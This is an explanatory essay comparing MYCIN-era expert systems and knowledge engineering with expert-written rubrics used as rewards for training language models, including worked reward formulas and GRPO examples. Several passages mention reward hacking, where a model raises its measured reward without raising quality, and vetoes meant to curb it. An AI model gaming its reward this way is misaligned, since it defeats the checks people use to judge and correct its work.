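# Expert-written grading rubrics for training AI models as a revival of knowledge engineering

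## Expert systems, their bottleneck, and training by graded answers

Expert-written grading rubrics are specialists' lists of weighted criteria for grading a language model's answers. Since 2024 AI developers have paid doctors, lawyers, bankers and other professionals to write them. Developers use some rubrics only to measure how good a model is and others to train it. In training, the model produces an answer, a second model (the judge) checks which criteria the answer meets, and the resulting score becomes the reward that training is meant to increase.

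Expert-written rubrics have a precedent in the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. To build these programs, computer scientists interviewed much the same sorts of specialists and wrote down what they knew as rules for the programs to apply. This work, called knowledge engineering, was slow. Experts struggled to say what they knew, the rules missed cases, and rules that had once worked went out of date. Rubrics also depend on specialists putting their judgment into words, so they may run into the same difficulties.

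### Inside an expert system

An expert system has two main parts. The rule base holds if-then rules from human specialists. The inference engine is a general program that applies those rules to a case and contains no medical or chemical knowledge of its own. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a Stanford book on the MYCIN program, adds that such a system should be understandable to its users and easy to extend with new knowledge.

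MYCIN advised physicians on bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them. Edward Shortliffe, a medical student, built it at Stanford in the 1970s with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and the physicians Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* (van Melle) includes one of its consultations. The patient, Fred Braun, is 55 and has bacteria growing in a blood culture. The physician enters the laboratory's findings so far, which are that the organism is unidentified, rod-shaped and gram-negative. He then answers questions about burns, fever and weakened immunity. He gives the gut as the place where the organism entered the body and adds a 6 to mark his uncertainty. After about fifty questions, MYCIN prints four candidate bacteria, including *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, and recommends gentamicin every eight hours for ten days, with a warning to modify the dose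 in renal failure.

A single rule shows what goes on underneath. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, works through one that deals with gram-negative rods like Braun's, though with laboratory values of his own. In plain English it runs:

- IF the organism stains gram-negative, and it is rod-shaped, and it is aerobic (it grows in the presence of oxygen),
- THEN there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

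The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true), chosen by the expert who supplied the rule. The patient's data carry certainty factors too. Suppose the stain is gram-negative with certainty 1.0, the shape is a rod with 0.8, and the organism is aerobic with 0.6. The engine checks the conditions in order and abandons the rule as soon as one scores 0.2 or less, a threshold the team picked by trial. All three pass, so the engine uses the lowest certainty, min(1.0, 0.8, 0.6) = 0.6, as its confidence in the whole premise and records Enterobacteriaceae as a hypothesis about this organism. Because the premise is uncertain, the hypothesis gets less than the expert's full 0.8.

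MYCIN finds the rules it needs by working backward from a goal, a procedure called backward chaining. In van Melle's example, the goal is to determine which organisms need treatment. One rule makes that depend on whether the organism is associated with significant disease. A rule for significant disease requires that the organism not be a contaminant. For a gram-positive organism from the blood, contamination depends on whether the laboratory added the enzyme penicillinase to the culture. No rule covers that, so the question goes to the physician. Typing WHY displays the rule that prompted the question, and typing it again displays the next rule in the chain. If the physician does not know the answer, MYCIN ignores the rule and continues.

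By the end, MYCIN had about 500 such rules and very little else. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) pointed out that the program had no model of physiology and no account of how a disease produces its symptoms. Its chains of reasoning were mostly short, and its abilities depended almost entirely on what the specialists had managed to put into the rules.

### The knowledge engineer and the bottleneck

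Knowledge engineers got the rules out of the specialists. Edward Feigenbaum, whose group at Stanford had been building such programs since 1965, describes the job in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977). The engineer works intensively with an expert, organizes what the expert knows so that a program can use it, and keeps rebuilding the program as the knowledge grows. Feigenbaum says he coined the term by shortening a colleague's "epistemological engineering", which he thought clever but unpronounceable.

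Building MYCIN took a lot of meetings, in which a physician would state a piece of medical knowledge in English and a programmer would turn it into code. Shortliffe could quickly show Cohen and Axline the effects of their rules in a working prototype, which kept them interested and exposed problems early.

Feigenbaum gives figures for a smaller system, PUFF, which interpreted breathing tests for a hospital in San Francisco. The engineers built it by removing the rules about infections from MYCIN and keeping the inference engine. They then worked through 100 selected cases with one lung specialist and extracted 55 rules. According to Feigenbaum, none of these rules appeared in any medical textbook. The work took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time and less than 20 person-weeks of the engineers', or under an hour per rule for the specialist and about a third of a week per rule for an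 engineer. On 150 new cases, the program's diagnoses agreed with the specialist's roughly 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match counted as agreement.

Feigenbaum presents PUFF as surprisingly quick to build, but it had a ready-made engine, one expert and one laboratory's tests to interpret. His group had more difficulty with DENDRAL, a much larger program that worked out the structure of molecules from instrument data. DENDRAL matched human experts only on the few families of molecules for which chemists had supplied specialist knowledge. In explaining what his group did next, Feigenbaum calls the acquisition of such knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in building useful programs, which is the source of the phrase "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". *Knowledge Engineering*, a later chapter of the MYCIN book, also traces the group's first encounter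 with the problem to DENDRAL. It defines knowledge acquisition as the transfer and transformation of expertise from some source into a program. Transformation is needed because what an expert says in conversation is not yet a rule.

The group responded by trying to do without the expert, so the idea of generating expert knowledge automatically is about as old as the complaint that experts are slow. The group wrote META-DENDRAL, a program that inferred rules from the measured spectra of known molecules. In some tests, it rediscovered rules that the chemists had earlier supplied by hand.

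The bottleneck has three parts, and they can fail separately.

**Elicitation** is getting experts to state what they know. Feigenbaum thought much of an expert's knowledge stays private because the expert is unable to share it, not because he is unwilling: "He knows more than he is aware of knowing." This is usually called tacit knowledge. His remedy was for a second person to draw it out by patiently analyzing a large number of very specific cases. The required format was also difficult. Van Melle reports that experts new to MYCIN had trouble with backward chaining, although some came to feel that writing rules had made their own decisions more consistent.

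**Coverage** means having a rule for every situation that matters. PUFF's expert was "sometimes surprised, sometimes frustrated" by gaps and contradictions that appeared only when the engineers ran new cases. Adding rules removed most of them. A rule also cannot use a fact that the program has no way to represent. In 1975 MYCIN could represent 65 clinical attributes, and Shortliffe admits that it was dubious to assume these included everything clinically relevant. Bobrow and colleagues observed that a rule base usually carries no record of where its knowledge stops. A user therefore cannot easily tell a case that the rules handle well from one that they handle by accident. The builders of Pride, a Xerox program for designing the paper path in copiers, accepted that some design knowledge would always be missing, so they made the program an assistant to a human engineer.

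**Maintenance** is keeping the rules correct as the field changes and new rules are added. MYCIN grew from 200 rules in 1975 to almost 500 in 1978. Around 1967, DENDRAL had nearly become unworkable as knowledge was added, and Feigenbaum credits that experience for his group's long commitment to rules, which an engineer can add or remove one at a time. Rules helped, but maintenance was still expensive, as it later was for XCON, a profitable program for configuring computer orders.

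### Why the industry shrank

The bottleneck does not fully explain the decline of the expert-systems industry. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a column in Communications of the ACM, describes a government-funded bubble around expert systems in the 1980s, which burst and began a two-decade slump. eCampusOntario's *A Brief History of Machine Learning and LLMs* points to exaggerated promises and to hardware. Ordinary microcomputers improved so quickly that customers stopped needing the expensive specialized machines on which many AI programs ran, and the field lost money and talent as the manufacturers of those machines declined. Industry pioneers who met in 2018 to discuss the decline, in a session transcribed as the Computer History Museum's *AI*, talked instead about how the companies were managed, how they earned revenue, the absence of standards, and the complexity of the systems. They also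 described the techniques as passing into existing products, where they would no longer count as an industry. The industry may also have been smaller than is often assumed. In Software Memories' *AI memories*, a writer who dealt with AI vendors in the 1980s recalls that the business never grew very large.

Complexity is the only one of these explanations that overlaps much with the bottleneck. Cheap microcomputers could ruin a company that sold specialized hardware without making anyone's rules worse. The industry's fate is therefore weak evidence of how serious the bottleneck was. The accounts that builders wrote while doing the work are better evidence, and they describe real trouble with all three parts in systems, several of which succeeded.

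### What a reward can grade

Language models get most of their knowledge by learning to predict enormous amounts of text, without engineers writing rules for them. This makes much of the knowledge engineer's former work unnecessary. However, predicting text does not teach a model which of its possible answers is good, so developers use reinforcement learning for that.

The model produces several answers to a prompt, and a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely. This cycle repeats over many prompts. For example, if a model makes four attempts at a mathematics problem and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, so the two correct attempts become more likely and the two wrong ones less likely. If all four attempts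 get the same reward, the model learns nothing from comparing them. The reward is the only information about quality that the algorithm receives, so a developer who cannot compute a sensible reward for some kind of work cannot train the model on it this way.

*The Rules of the Game*, a May 2026 survey of rubric research by Liu, Jin and colleagues, describes two established ways of computing one.

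Rewards from human preferences start with people comparing pairs of answers and choosing the better. Developers then train a separate network, the reward model, to give a score r to any answer so that the scores predict the choices. A common form of the prediction is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

so that a lead of one point means that people should prefer answer A about 73 percent of the time, and a lead of two points about 88 percent. The great advantage is reach. People can compare two poems, or two apologies to a customer, without being able to define a good one. But a comparison is only as good as the person making it, and a rater with no medical training will struggle to tell a safe drug dose from a dangerous one when both answers are fluent. Paying doctors to do the comparing helps with that. It still records only which answer won, and the doctor's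 reasons disappear. Liu and colleagues fault reward models on complex open-ended tasks for just this opacity, and for generalizing poorly.

Automatically checked rewards avoid human opinion. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program compares the model's final answer with it. If the task is to write code, a program runs the code against tests. The method suits work that is hard to do but easy to check, and Liu and colleagues credit it with strong progress in mathematics and programming. However, a check on the final answer gives full marks to a correct result that came from bad reasoning, and most professional work has no final answer to check. For example, there is no reference answer for a letter to a frightened patient or a memo on whether to buy a company. Training only on the parts of medicine and law that fit into multiple-choice questions would give the model practice at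 exams rather than at the work itself.

That left a large area of work that people pay for and that neither method could grade well. An obvious stopgap is to have another language model mark each answer out of ten. Liu and colleagues warn that this kind of holistic judgment, which gives an overall verdict without listed criteria, can be unstable, unreliable or biased.

A rubric gives the judge a more definite task. For a question about treating Fred Braun, one criterion might be that the answer says to modify the gentamicin dose in renal failure. The judge then has to check only whether the answer contains that warning, which is far easier than deciding whether the answer is good medicine. The reward is a weighted sum over many such checks. The medical judgment has gone into choosing the criteria and weights, so someone who knows medicine has to choose them.

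### From 2024 to 2026

Rubrics come from schools and universities, where teachers have long used them to mark essays. Their use on language models began with little help from outside specialists. The survey by Liu and colleagues includes several evaluations from 2024, such as WildBench and LLM-Rubric, that grade answers against checklists or separate dimensions of quality. It dates OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards to the same year. This training method scored a model's answers to risky requests against short statements about how a safe answer should look. The statements reflected company policy, so the researchers could write them without outside experts.

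In 2025, professionals began writing the rubrics, first for evaluation. OpenAI's HealthBench graded medical conversations against criteria written by physicians. PRBench did something similar for law and finance, and ProfBench for several fields that normally require an advanced degree. That year, researchers also began in earnest to use rubrics as rewards. Rubrics as Rewards trained models this way on medicine and science, and DR Tulu, a system for writing long research reports, used rubrics that changed during training.

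Since then, rubric training has quickly grown into a research field. Of the 23 methods for training a model with rubrics that Liu and colleagues chart, one dates from 2024, nine from 2025 and thirteen from 2026, even though their survey appeared in May of that year. Such counts favor recent methods, and Liu and colleagues warn that they may have missed relevant work.

Experts are less prominent in that field than the hiring of doctors and bankers would suggest. Liu and colleagues sort the ways of constructing rubrics into direct generation, contrastive generation, iterative refinement, and online or co-evolving generation, with no separate category for writing by experts. In Rubrics as Rewards, for instance, a language model drafted the criteria. Developers' private use of the rubrics they buy is harder to see. Liu and colleagues end their survey with five open problems: reward hacking (raising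 the measured reward without raising the quality it stands for), generalization, bias, personalization and safety. The list does not include getting criteria from specialists or keeping those criteria up to date.

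## How a rubric becomes a reward, and how it differs from a rule base

The training step is much the same whoever writes the criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, for example, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions from medicine and science. Each prompt had its own rubric, with seven or eight criteria on average.

### One training step

For each prompt, the model in training, which never saw the rubric, wrote 16 answers. They differed because a language model picks each next word partly at random. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged them. In the version described here, it considered each criterion separately and returned 1 if the answer met it and 0 if not, which comes to about 120 decisions per prompt. A formula then combined the decisions on each answer into one reward.

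Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula. Criteria that describe something a good answer contains have positive weights, and criteria that describe a fault have negative ones. If w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 when the judge finds the criterion true of the answer and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

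The reward is the sum of the weights of the positive criteria that the answer meets and the absolute weights of the faults that it avoids, divided by the total of all the absolute weights. It lies between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues point out that automatic checking of a mathematics answer is a special case, with a single criterion of weight 1.

Suppose a physician asks a model how to treat Fred Braun, the patient from the MYCIN consultation, while the laboratory is still identifying the gram-negative rods in his blood. An invented rubric for this prompt might be:

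- Drug (+5): recommends an antibiotic that works against gram-negative rods.
- Kidneys (+3): says to modify the dose in renal failure.
- Review (+2): says to reconsider the drug once the laboratory has identified the organism.
- Made-up dose (−4): gives a dose in milligrams, although the prompt does not include the patient's weight.

The absolute weights add up to 14. Answer A recommends a suitable drug and a later review but doesn't mention the kidneys or give a dose. It earns 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 points, so its reward is 11/14 = 0.79. Answer B meets all three positive criteria but includes a made-up dose. It earns 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 points, for a reward of 0.71. A scores slightly higher, even though only B mentions the kidneys. This depends on the expert's weight of −4 for the fault. At −3 the two answers would tie, and at −2 B would score higher.

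Gunjal and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues both turn these rewards into a change in the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024 for training models on mathematics. For answer i, GRPO computes an advantage, which measures how far the answer's reward lies above or below the average of its group (all the answers to the same prompt):

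$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The standard deviation is also that of the group's rewards, and a positive advantage makes an answer more likely. Here is a group of four, where C recommends a drug and nothing else, and D only suggests calling a specialist:

| Answer | Positive criteria met | Makes up a dose | Points | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | drug, review | no | 11 | 0.79 | +0.93 |
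| B | drug, kidneys, review | yes | 10 | 0.71 | +0.56 |
| C | drug | no | 9 | 0.64 | +0.19 |
| D | none | no | 4 | 0.29 | −1.67 |

B becomes more likely despite its made-up dose because it scores above the group's average. If C and D had been flawless answers with 14 points each, the average would have been 0.88, and both A and B would have become less likely. So a negative weight lowers a faulty answer's score relative to the other answers, but training can still make that answer more likely.

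The advantage also applies to the whole answer. GRPO reinforces every word of B, including the sentence with the made-up dose, because the judge's separate decisions have been added into a single reward. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) write in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* that rubrics give the training algorithm targeted feedback about which aspects of a task need improvement. They work at Surge AI, which sells expert-written training data. I think that with a single summed reward, the feedback becomes targeted only over many comparisons. If answers that mention the kidneys keep scoring higher than those that don't, the model gradually mentions the kidneys more often.

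A criterion has no effect on a training step if all the answers in a group meet it or none do. If they all recommend a suitable drug, for example, each gets the same 5 points, and subtracting the mean removes those points. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore keep the human-chosen weights for evaluating the model but shift the emphasis during training toward criteria it can currently learn from.

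Most methods also limit how far the model can move. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the typical objective as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward for answers y to prompts x. The second is a penalty that grows as the model's answers drift from those of a reference model, which is usually the same model before this training began. A larger β increases the penalty for a given amount of drift.

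### Other ways of computing the reward

Some variants of the formula change the rewards but not the advantages that GRPO computes from them. Under the standard formula, D gets 0.29 for avoiding a fault, though it is no help at all. *MetaRubric* (2026) subtracts a fixed offset and divides by the total weight minus that offset. With the fault's weight as the offset, A gets 0.70, B 0.60, C 0.50 and D 0. These rewards are easier to read, since a useless answer now scores zero, but the advantages are exactly the same because every reward in the group is shifted and rescaled in the same way.

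A bigger change is to let the judge combine the criteria itself, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation. The judge reads the answer and the whole rubric, including labels such as "Essential" or "Optional", and gives one overall score from 1 to 10. This avoids setting numerical weights by hand and lets the judge treat a combination of faults as worse than their sum. However, it brings back some of the opacity that rubrics were supposed to remove, because nobody can recompute the score from its parts.

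Implicit aggregation nevertheless gave Gunjal and colleagues their best overall results. They tested models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training. A model trained on a judge's overall scores reached 23.9 percent when the judge had no rubric and 35.9 percent when it had one. The rubric format doesn't account for all of that gain. A language model had drafted the rubrics using reference answers, and a model scored 31.7 percent after training with a judge that simply compared each answer with the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weighted sums more brittle but easier to interpret, and they leave the choice to practitioners.

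All-or-nothing scoring gives a reward of 1 only if an answer passes every criterion. This appeals in medicine, where a good explanation does not make up for a dangerous dose. Mehta and colleagues use it to rank finished models on their benchmark of complex instructions, which has 10 to 40 criteria per prompt. The best model on their June 2026 leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 40.4 percent of the tasks. Even small failure rates lower the score sharply, since a model that meets each of 20 criteria 95 percent of the time, independently, meets all 20 only 36 percent of the time.

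With grading that strict, all four answers about Fred Braun would get 0 in training, so the model would learn nothing from comparing them. Mehta and colleagues instead train on the fraction of criteria met, so an answer that meets 28 out of 30 gets a higher reward than one that meets 15. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues make the same argument for partial credit in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*.

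Mehta and colleagues also give a more general formula that puts the criteria into separate groups:

$$r = \text{required} + \alpha \cdot \text{bonus} - \beta \cdot \text{penalty}$$

Here "required" and "bonus" are the fractions of those criteria that the answer meets, and "penalty" is the fraction of penalty criteria that it violates. They call this arrangement asymmetric because missing a bonus doesn't lower the reward and avoiding a fault doesn't raise it. Under GRPO, that asymmetry mostly vanishes, because subtracting β for a fault and adding β for its absence differ by a constant, which cancels when the algorithm subtracts the mean.

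The grouping changes how much each criterion counts. Suppose the drug and kidney criteria are required, the review is a bonus, and the made-up dose is a penalty. A gets 0.5 + α and B gets 1 + α − β, so B scores higher if β is less than 0.5. Criteria within a group count equally, so the score no longer reflects the expert's view that the drug matters more than the kidneys (5 against 3). In their training on complex instructions, Mehta and colleagues treated every criterion as required, so the formula reduced to the fraction of criteria met.

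The last variant is the veto, where one serious fault cancels everything else. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary reward by a 1 or a 0 for each of a special set of criteria, which it adds to discourage reward hacking:

$$r_{\text{veto}} = r \times \prod_j s_j$$

If an answer violates even one veto, the product is zero. With a veto on made-up doses, B's reward falls from 0.71 to 0 and its advantage from +0.56 to −1.39, so it now ranks below D, which only suggested calling a specialist. Doctors could reasonably disagree about whether that order is right, and whoever chooses the veto has to decide.

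*V-Rubrics* (2026) uses a similar veto for questions about images, and gives partial credit for positive criteria only when there is no confirmed violation. *CARE* cites earlier work as showing that vetoes can be effective. This work includes *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, in which Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) used thousands of rubrics to train a model for creative and other open-ended writing.

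One rubric in the medical data from Gunjal and colleagues shows why a developer might want a veto. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The textbook formula yields 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of amount), but the reference answer gives only about 150 mEq at first, because rapid overcorrection is harmful. An answer that applies the formula correctly, uses all the patient's data, and recommends the full 780 mEq without mentioning the risk would still earn 8 points under the standard scoring formula. The absolute values of the rubric's weights add up to 23, so the score would be 0.35.

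Within a MYCIN rule, a strong match on one condition could not make up for a failure on another, because a single failed condition kept the rule from applying. A veto gives a rubric some of the same strictness. It also makes the judge's mistakes more serious, since a veto triggered by mistake removes the entire reward for a good answer.

The exact choice of weights may matter less than the Fred Braun example suggests. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the trained model scored 38.8 percent on HealthBench, compared with 37.2 percent with the labels. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9 percent, so a broad set of criteria seems to have helped more than careful weighting. Removing the criteria about faults left the score at 37.2 percent, but a language model had written those criteria, and Gunjal and colleagues suspect they were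 too generic because anticipating a model's worst mistakes takes human expertise. The result therefore doesn't show that fault criteria written by a doctor would be useless.

### Rules and criteria compared

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge calls the billions of dollars now going to doctors, PhDs and other specialists "a large-scale reprise" of the expert-systems era. He is writing about demonstrations, where experts write down their reasoning and models learn to imitate it. Extending the comparison to rubrics, part by part, is analysis rather than an established view.

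The criteria in a rubric correspond to the rules in a rule base, because specialists supply both. The judge corresponds roughly to the inference engine, because it applies the criteria to a case. But MYCIN's inference engine contained no medical knowledge, whereas a judge has learned a good deal of it from its training text. The model being trained, which writes the advice, has no counterpart in MYCIN.

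I think the most important difference is that a rule helps to produce an answer, while a criterion only helps a judge to recognize a good one. MYCIN's rules had to supply every step from the laboratory report to gentamicin. The criterion about the kidneys contains no steps and rewards an answer that mentions renal failure, however the model got there.

That makes the expert's job easier in one way, because a physician can write a criterion without thinking about backward chaining. But the method depends on what the model can already do. If none of the 16 answers mentions renal failure, the criterion has no effect on that step. The rubric writers who work with Mehta and colleagues therefore test leading models on their draft prompts and adjust the difficulty until the models succeed only some of the time.

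Some criteria contain the knowledge itself. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives an example from finance: "States shocking basis causes nonlinear effects in margin calls". The bicarbonate rubric likewise requires a recommendation of about 150 mEq. Such a criterion resembles the THEN part of a rule without the IF part. In MYCIN, a reader could tell from a rule's conditions which patients it covered. In the bicarbonate rubric, the conditions are among the patient's age, weight and blood values in the prompt, and the criterion does not identify which of them made 150 the right number. The model has to learn that from many such cases, if it learns it at all.

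Rules and criteria also differ in scope. MYCIN needed only about 500 rules because each one applied to every patient who met its conditions. The medical data from Gunjal and colleagues contains about 155,000 machine-written criteria, each of which applies to a single prompt. HealthBench has 48,562 criteria written by physicians for its 5,000 conversations. Criteria can be more general. Shan and Shao place rubrics at one end of a scale and the fixed principles of a "constitution", which apply to every prompt, at the other. When Gunjal and colleagues used one generic list for all prompts, with items such as being concise and containing correct information, the trained model did worse than with rubrics for individual prompts. They attribute this to the generic list missing requirements and common mistakes specific to each prompt.

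The criteria written for one patient do not cover the next. Training on them helps with the next patient only if the model generalizes, and no expert wrote down how it should do that. The 155,000 criteria therefore do not amount to 300 times MYCIN's knowledge.

Rubric criteria rarely build on each other, unlike MYCIN's chained rules. Gunjal and colleagues want a judge to be able to assess each criterion on its own. *AMARIS* (2026), a system that revises rubrics during training, allows links of the form "Rule B applies only if Rule A is met". Such a link turns a check on or off but does not derive a new fact about the patient for other criteria to use.

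An engine executes a rule literally and gives the same result each time it runs on the same data, whereas a judge has to interpret a criterion. Interpretation often helps, because the judge can accept "reduce the dose if the kidneys are failing" as a match for the criterion about renal failure without anyone listing the possible phrasings.

The judge's interpretation of a rubric can also cause problems. Shan and Shao warn that a rubric's wording and formatting can change the scores. In an example from Mehta and colleagues, a criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge applied it to the phrase "his heart". The criterion's author had to specify that it meant poetic alliteration, with repeated stressed consonants at the start of words.

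The last criterion in the bicarbonate rubric has the heading "Avoid Overcorrection Risk", but its text describes an answer that fails to mention the risks of rapid overcorrection. The criterion has a weight of −1 in the published example. In the training runs with weighted sums, however, Gunjal and colleagues gave such criteria a positive weight of 0.9 because they took them to describe the *avoidance* of a fault. With that positive weight, an expert system would have applied the text literally and rewarded the model for leaving out the risks. A judge that reads the heading and the text together might or might not interpret the criterion as its author intended. The expert system's mistake would have been easier to find because it would have been the same every time.

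Rubrics and rule bases differ in degree, because ordinary code can check some rubric criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses code wherever it can, to leave less room for exploitation, and uses a model for the rest. Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, documentation for a programming framework, treats the whole rubric as a piece of code that returns a number. Its introductory example returns 1.0 for a message of 5 to 20 characters and 0 otherwise. This rule is as literal as any in MYCIN, and it works because length is easy to count, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a letter will reassure a frightened patient.

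Finally, rules stay in the finished system, where a user can read them with a command like MYCIN's WHY and an engineer can delete them. A rubric criterion affects the model only through small changes to billions of numerical parameters, called weights (unrelated to the weights in the rubric). The rubric's text stays in the developer's files and is not part of the model that answers the physician, so deleting a line from it leaves the trained model unchanged.

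Mahmoud and colleagues track this absorption during training. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, have it answer 300 test prompts, and measure how likely the same model would be to write those answers without the rubric. The gap between the answers' likelihood with and without the rubric shows how much difference the instructions still make. When an accurate judge supplied the rewards, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, so the model was increasingly writing without the rubric what it would have written with it. When the judge was weak, the gap stopped narrowing or widened again partway through. This method measures how much of the rubrics the model has absorbed overall, but it can't show which criterion lies behind a particular sentence.

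Millidge concludes from his comparison that if frontier models need so much carefully designed expert data, they probably still lack the core ability to learn that a truly general system would have. He moved his forecasts slightly later as a result. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel quotes him in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) and adds that either models will soon learn on the job, which makes training them in one skill after another pointless, or they won't, which means general AI is not close. A reader in a LessWrong discussion, *we run out of data in 2028-2031*, takes the opposing view, granting that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data but replying that it still counts.

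For rubrics, the disagreement depends partly on whether training on one set of prompts helps with others. Mehta and colleagues report that it can. They trained a small model on about 900 single-message prompts with expert-written rubrics, and its score on MultiChallenge, another group's test of longer conversations, rose from 41.1 to 51.2 percent. This is an advantage over a rule base, because a MYCIN rule could not help with a case outside its conditions. But the figures come from a single training run, and the skill that carried over was keeping track of many instructions at once. The experiment did not test the harder question of whether a model that has learned the right bicarbonate dose for one patient will choose better for the next.

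## Drawing criteria out of experts

A judge can check only what the rubric's writer managed to put into words. Knowledge engineers faced the same limit with rules, and in the 1980s psychologists began to test which ways of questioning experts drew out the most knowledge. Rubric writers have adopted some of those methods and dropped others.

### Four ways of questioning an expert

The builders of early expert systems relied on interviews, which could take months. In the summer of 1983, the psychologist Robert Hoffman looked for a quicker method at a US Army mapping laboratory, where specialists worked out the rock, soil, vegetation and buildings of an area from aerial photographs. One specialist said from a photograph that people sent to the area were likely to catch certain bacterial infections, because the pattern of ponds and vegetation in that climate suggested the bacteria.

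Hoffman (1984), in *Methodological preliminaries to the development of an expert system*, compared four methods of drawing knowledge out of an expert, partly by counting how many inferences the expert stated per minute. "I would expect to see more ponds if the area were glaciated" is an inference, whereas "The hills have sharp ridges" is a description.

| Method | The expert's task | Expert's time | Inferences per minute |
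|---|---|---|---|
| Standard analysis | Analyze an area in the usual way, with maps and other sources | At least 10 hours | Not counted |
| Structured interview | Correct a prepared list of over 1,400 entries | About 10 hours | 1.2 |
| Tough cases | Discuss a puzzling image with a colleague | 30 or 60 minutes per image | 1.8 |
| Limited information | Interpret photographs without maps or other context | 15 minutes per item | 2 to 3 |

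Hoffman was certain that the standard analysis would have the lowest rate. A specialist can spend hours drawing map overlays and show only one or two instances of refined reasoning. In the limited-information task, the experts had to reason from the photographs without maps, which made them hesitant but talkative.

One of the tough cases was a coastal airfield that the Navy had used for airships in World War II. A later owner had built and tested weather balloons there, and one hangar had become a furniture factory. The two interpreters repeatedly proposed an explanation, then looked for features that should be present or absent if it were true. Their transcript contains 109 inferences or hypotheses and 56 descriptions.

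These rates come from one or two experts and include only the expert's time. The list for the structured interview took about 60 hours to prepare, and with those hours included, the interview produced roughly one inference every six minutes. Recorded discussions also had to be transcribed, which took about two minutes for every minute of tape. Hoffman's rates are therefore most useful when experts are scarce and assistants are cheap.

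*Eliciting knowledge from experts* (Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1995) sorts all elicitation techniques into three groups, following a 1987 article by Hoffman. An engineer can analyze the tasks that experts usually perform, interview the experts, or give them contrived tasks that expose their reasoning without necessarily asking about it. *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques* (Schweickert, Burton and colleagues) used two contrived tasks to study lighting for industrial inspection. The engineers inferred rules from the information the expert asked for in a game of "twenty questions" and from the way the expert classified lighting solutions in a card sort.

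Thinking aloud, which had worked well in Hoffman's tough cases, did badly in a later controlled comparison. Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues (1990), in *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques*, tested four techniques:

- a structured interview;
- a card sort;
- a laddered grid, which maps how an expert's concepts fit above and below one another;
- protocol analysis, in which the expert talks through a problem and an engineer extracts knowledge from the transcript.

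The subjects were sixteen archaeologists, eight experts on flint tools and eight on pottery. Protocol analysis was the least efficient technique, although engineers commonly used it. This conflicts with Hoffman's result, probably because the two studies counted different things. Looking back on these experiments in *The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods*, Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow (1999) note that protocol analysis eventually captured a lot of knowledge but used a lot of resources.

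Shadbolt and colleagues acknowledge that the experimental evidence is weak. Twenty experts in the same subject are hard to assemble and expensive to test. Researchers usually had no complete body of knowledge to compare the results with, because nobody more expert was available to write one. Final-year students are easier to recruit, and their teachers can supply the right answers, but students may not solve problems the way experts do. Results also conflicted. Burton and colleagues found that showing experts their knowledge as rough rules affected how much the session produced, but a later experiment with three times as many subjects found no effect. The contrived tasks generally performed well, and software versions of the techniques did no better than pen and paper.

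Burton and colleagues ran elicitation sessions with people who knew nothing about the subject, and those people built plausible knowledge bases from common sense alone. The result is awkward for anyone buying expertise, because a reader who doesn't know the subject either could easily mistake such a knowledge base for an expert's work.

### Reporting a decision or justifying it

All these techniques assume the expert already has the knowledge in some form and that a good question will bring it out. Paul Compton, of the University of New South Wales (UNSW), and R. Jansen rejected that assumption in a 1990 paper. According to UNSW's *Ripple Down Rules*, a page taken from Compton's website, they argued that experts can never explain how they reach a conclusion, and instead justify it in a way that fits a particular context.

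The physician who gives Fred Braun gentamicin might tell a surgeon that the drug works against the gut bacteria behind such infections, and tell a kidney specialist that Braun's kidneys are healthy enough for it. Both reasons are true and useful, but neither necessarily describes how the physician chose the drug.

*Situated cognition and knowledge acquisition research*, a first-person retrospective on this work, restates the claim in terms of what people *can* do, which is create explanations that justify a decision in its context. Compton and Jansen concluded that engineers should gather knowledge one case at a time. Compton's method, ripple-down rules, does this by adding a correction whenever a system already in use gets a case wrong.

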